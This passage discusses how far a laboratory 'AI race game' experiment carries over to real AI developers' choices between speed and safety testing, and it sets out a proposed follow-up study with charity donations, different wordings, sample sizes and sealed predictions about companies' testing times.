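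The race game lasts minutes, while AI developers compete over years, and some reactions fade quickly. In a field experiment that Levitt and List describe, workers who received a gift from their employer worked harder than other workers for only a few hours. Airline pilots' flights ran late more often in the week after a pay cut, then returned to normal. Players in the race game respond to a move they saw moments earlier, so the game may exaggerate how strongly a company would respond six months after a rival's release. The game is also too short to show slower changes, such as growing complacency after several lucky escapes or growing trust between rivals.

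**Founders who chose to race.** Every player in the game has to race. People outside the game can avoid a choice they dislike, and in one experiment many participants paid to get out of a game about sharing money. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company that builds it, so founders are probably more optimistic about the risk than the average player. If so, the game understates how much risk founders take. But some founders may enter the race because they expect to be more careful than the companies already in it.

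People who volunteer for research may also differ from those who refuse. List's card dealers who had refused to come to the laboratory later treated buyers somewhat worse at the show than those who had agreed, though there were too few dealers to be sure. If AI staff are similar, a study of volunteers will make the industry look more careful than it is.

**Law and reputation.** No regulator, court or customer punishes a player for choosing Unsafe, so the game should overstate how much risk developers take where outsiders can detect it. The card dealers were reliable about quality when buyers could check it, but much less so otherwise. A company worried about its reputation may likewise take care over the tests it publishes and neglect those whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice.

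### Why losing a bonus is not a catastrophe

A player who has a setback in the AI race game usually loses a little over £2 but keeps the £2 fee for taking part. In a nine-round race at the highest level of risk, one more Unsafe choice earns 2.8 pence and adds ten percentage points to the winner's chance of a setback. Someone who is sure to win and still takes that gamble has been careless with a small amount of money, which is no evidence that they would accept a 10% chance of killing people for any sum.

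A bigger bonus would not solve the problem. People can reasonably be relaxed about small losses because they face many small gambles, and the good results make up for the bad ones. A catastrophe that ends the race for everyone can't average out in this way, because the profits from earlier years would not make up for it. A developer that ran a 10% risk of such a catastrophe each year would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten years.

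In the experiments, the person who takes the risk is also the one who loses the bonus, and they have read the rules and agreed to play. An AI disaster could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and those who died could not be compensated.

Real catastrophes may also be very unlikely, and rare events are hard to study in experiments. If a disaster happened in one race in a thousand, 172 races, about the number in the published experiment, would have an 84% chance of producing none. Players would be reacting to a probability stated in the instructions, without having seen a disaster happen.

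Experiments can still reproduce part of the structure of a catastrophe, such as whether careful players suffer along with careless ones. They can also include real harm on a small scale, as in Falk and Szech's experiment, where mice died. A less unpleasant method is to let participants' careless choices cancel a real donation to charity. Participants would then weigh their own money against help for somebody else. This is closer to a developer's choice than risking their own bonus, though the stakes are still far lower than in a catastrophe.

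### A study that would test transfer

A new race experiment could use a donation of this kind. Suppose researchers set aside £5 for a medical charity on behalf of each player. A Safe choice moves the player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moves the player one and a half steps and earns an extra 10p, but has a 5% chance of cancelling that player's donation. The race ends at random, as in the published game, and the computer then determines which donations are cancelled. A player's first Unsafe choice therefore earns an extra 10p and costs the charity 25p on average. Players who lose the race can still have their donation cancelled, so unlike in the published game, those who are behind still have something to lose by choosing Unsafe.

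Some players would have a rival and others would not. Between rivals, the player who gets further wins £4, and tied players get £2 each. Every player without a rival gets £2. An Unsafe choice earns the same 10p and does the same expected harm in both versions, but only players with a rival can use it to win a bigger prize. People who care only about money will choose Unsafe in both versions, and those who care a great deal about the charity will choose Safe in both. The comparison measures how many people are in between, willing to give up 10p for the charity but not a better chance of £4.

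The researchers would describe each version of the game in two ways. Half of the players in each version would choose between A and B with no story. The other half would play as AI companies and choose between full and shortened safety testing. If having a rival made players less careful only in the AI story, those players might be acting out what they had heard about AI companies.

Neutral wording can't remove every association players bring to a game. Levitt and List describe how the Orma, a people in Kenya, saw that a game about contributing to a common fund resembled their own village collections for roads and schools, and gave generously. An AI engineer playing a race between A and B may likewise think of their employer. Researchers should ask players afterwards what the game reminded them of.

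In half of the pairs, the computer would give one randomly chosen player a head start of one step. The players' first choices would then show the effect of being ahead or behind, because nobody could have gained the lead by preferring the Unsafe option. By the time of later choices, players could have gained the lead that way.

For each of the two wordings, the researchers might recruit 300 people to play alone and 200 pairs, for a total of 1,400 online participants. If choices vary as much as in the published game, with a correlation of 0.5 between paired players, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rival effect of about six percentage points under either wording, or a difference of about eight points between the two effects. For the first-round gap between leaders and followers, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more.

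Staff of AI companies would be much harder to recruit. The researchers could give 200 of them the AI story and have 100 play alone and 100 in pairs, which is enough to detect a rival effect of about 11 points. They should recruit the staff through professional networks and not tell employers who took part. They might multiply all the sums by ten, including the donation, to keep the attention of well-paid people. Some online participants should play for the larger sums too, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the job from that of the money.

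Suppose the shares of Unsafe choices came out like this:

| Participants and wording | Alone | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Online, A and B | 30% | 45% |
| Online, AI story | 25% | 42% |
| AI company staff, AI story | 12% | 28% |

The staff would be much more careful than the public, but a rival would raise Unsafe choices by 15 to 17 points in every row. That would be good evidence for the direction of the effect among people like these. It wouldn't show that companies behave the same way, because none of the staff would be deciding for their company.

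To test that, the researchers would have to predict companies' decisions in advance. They might predict that when a rival's new model overtakes a company's best one, the company will spend less time testing its next major release than it spent on the last. They would need to define a major release, decide how to measure overtaking, and set an end date. They would also need someone to record the testing time, perhaps evaluators like those from METR who already work inside Anthropic. The predictions should have a public timestamp but stay sealed until the companies have decided, because a company that read them might try to prove them wrong.

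A second team should make its own predictions without seeing the experiment. If it did just as well, the experiment would have added nothing. Beating chance is too easy a standard. Someone tossing a coin would get 15 or more of 20 releases right only about 2% of the time, but a team that always predicted "shorter" could score very well, because improving tools may shorten testing every year whatever rivals do. The researchers should therefore also make predictions for companies that no rival has overtaken. If testing time falls just as much at those companies, the shorter tests are no evidence that the laboratory result carries over.
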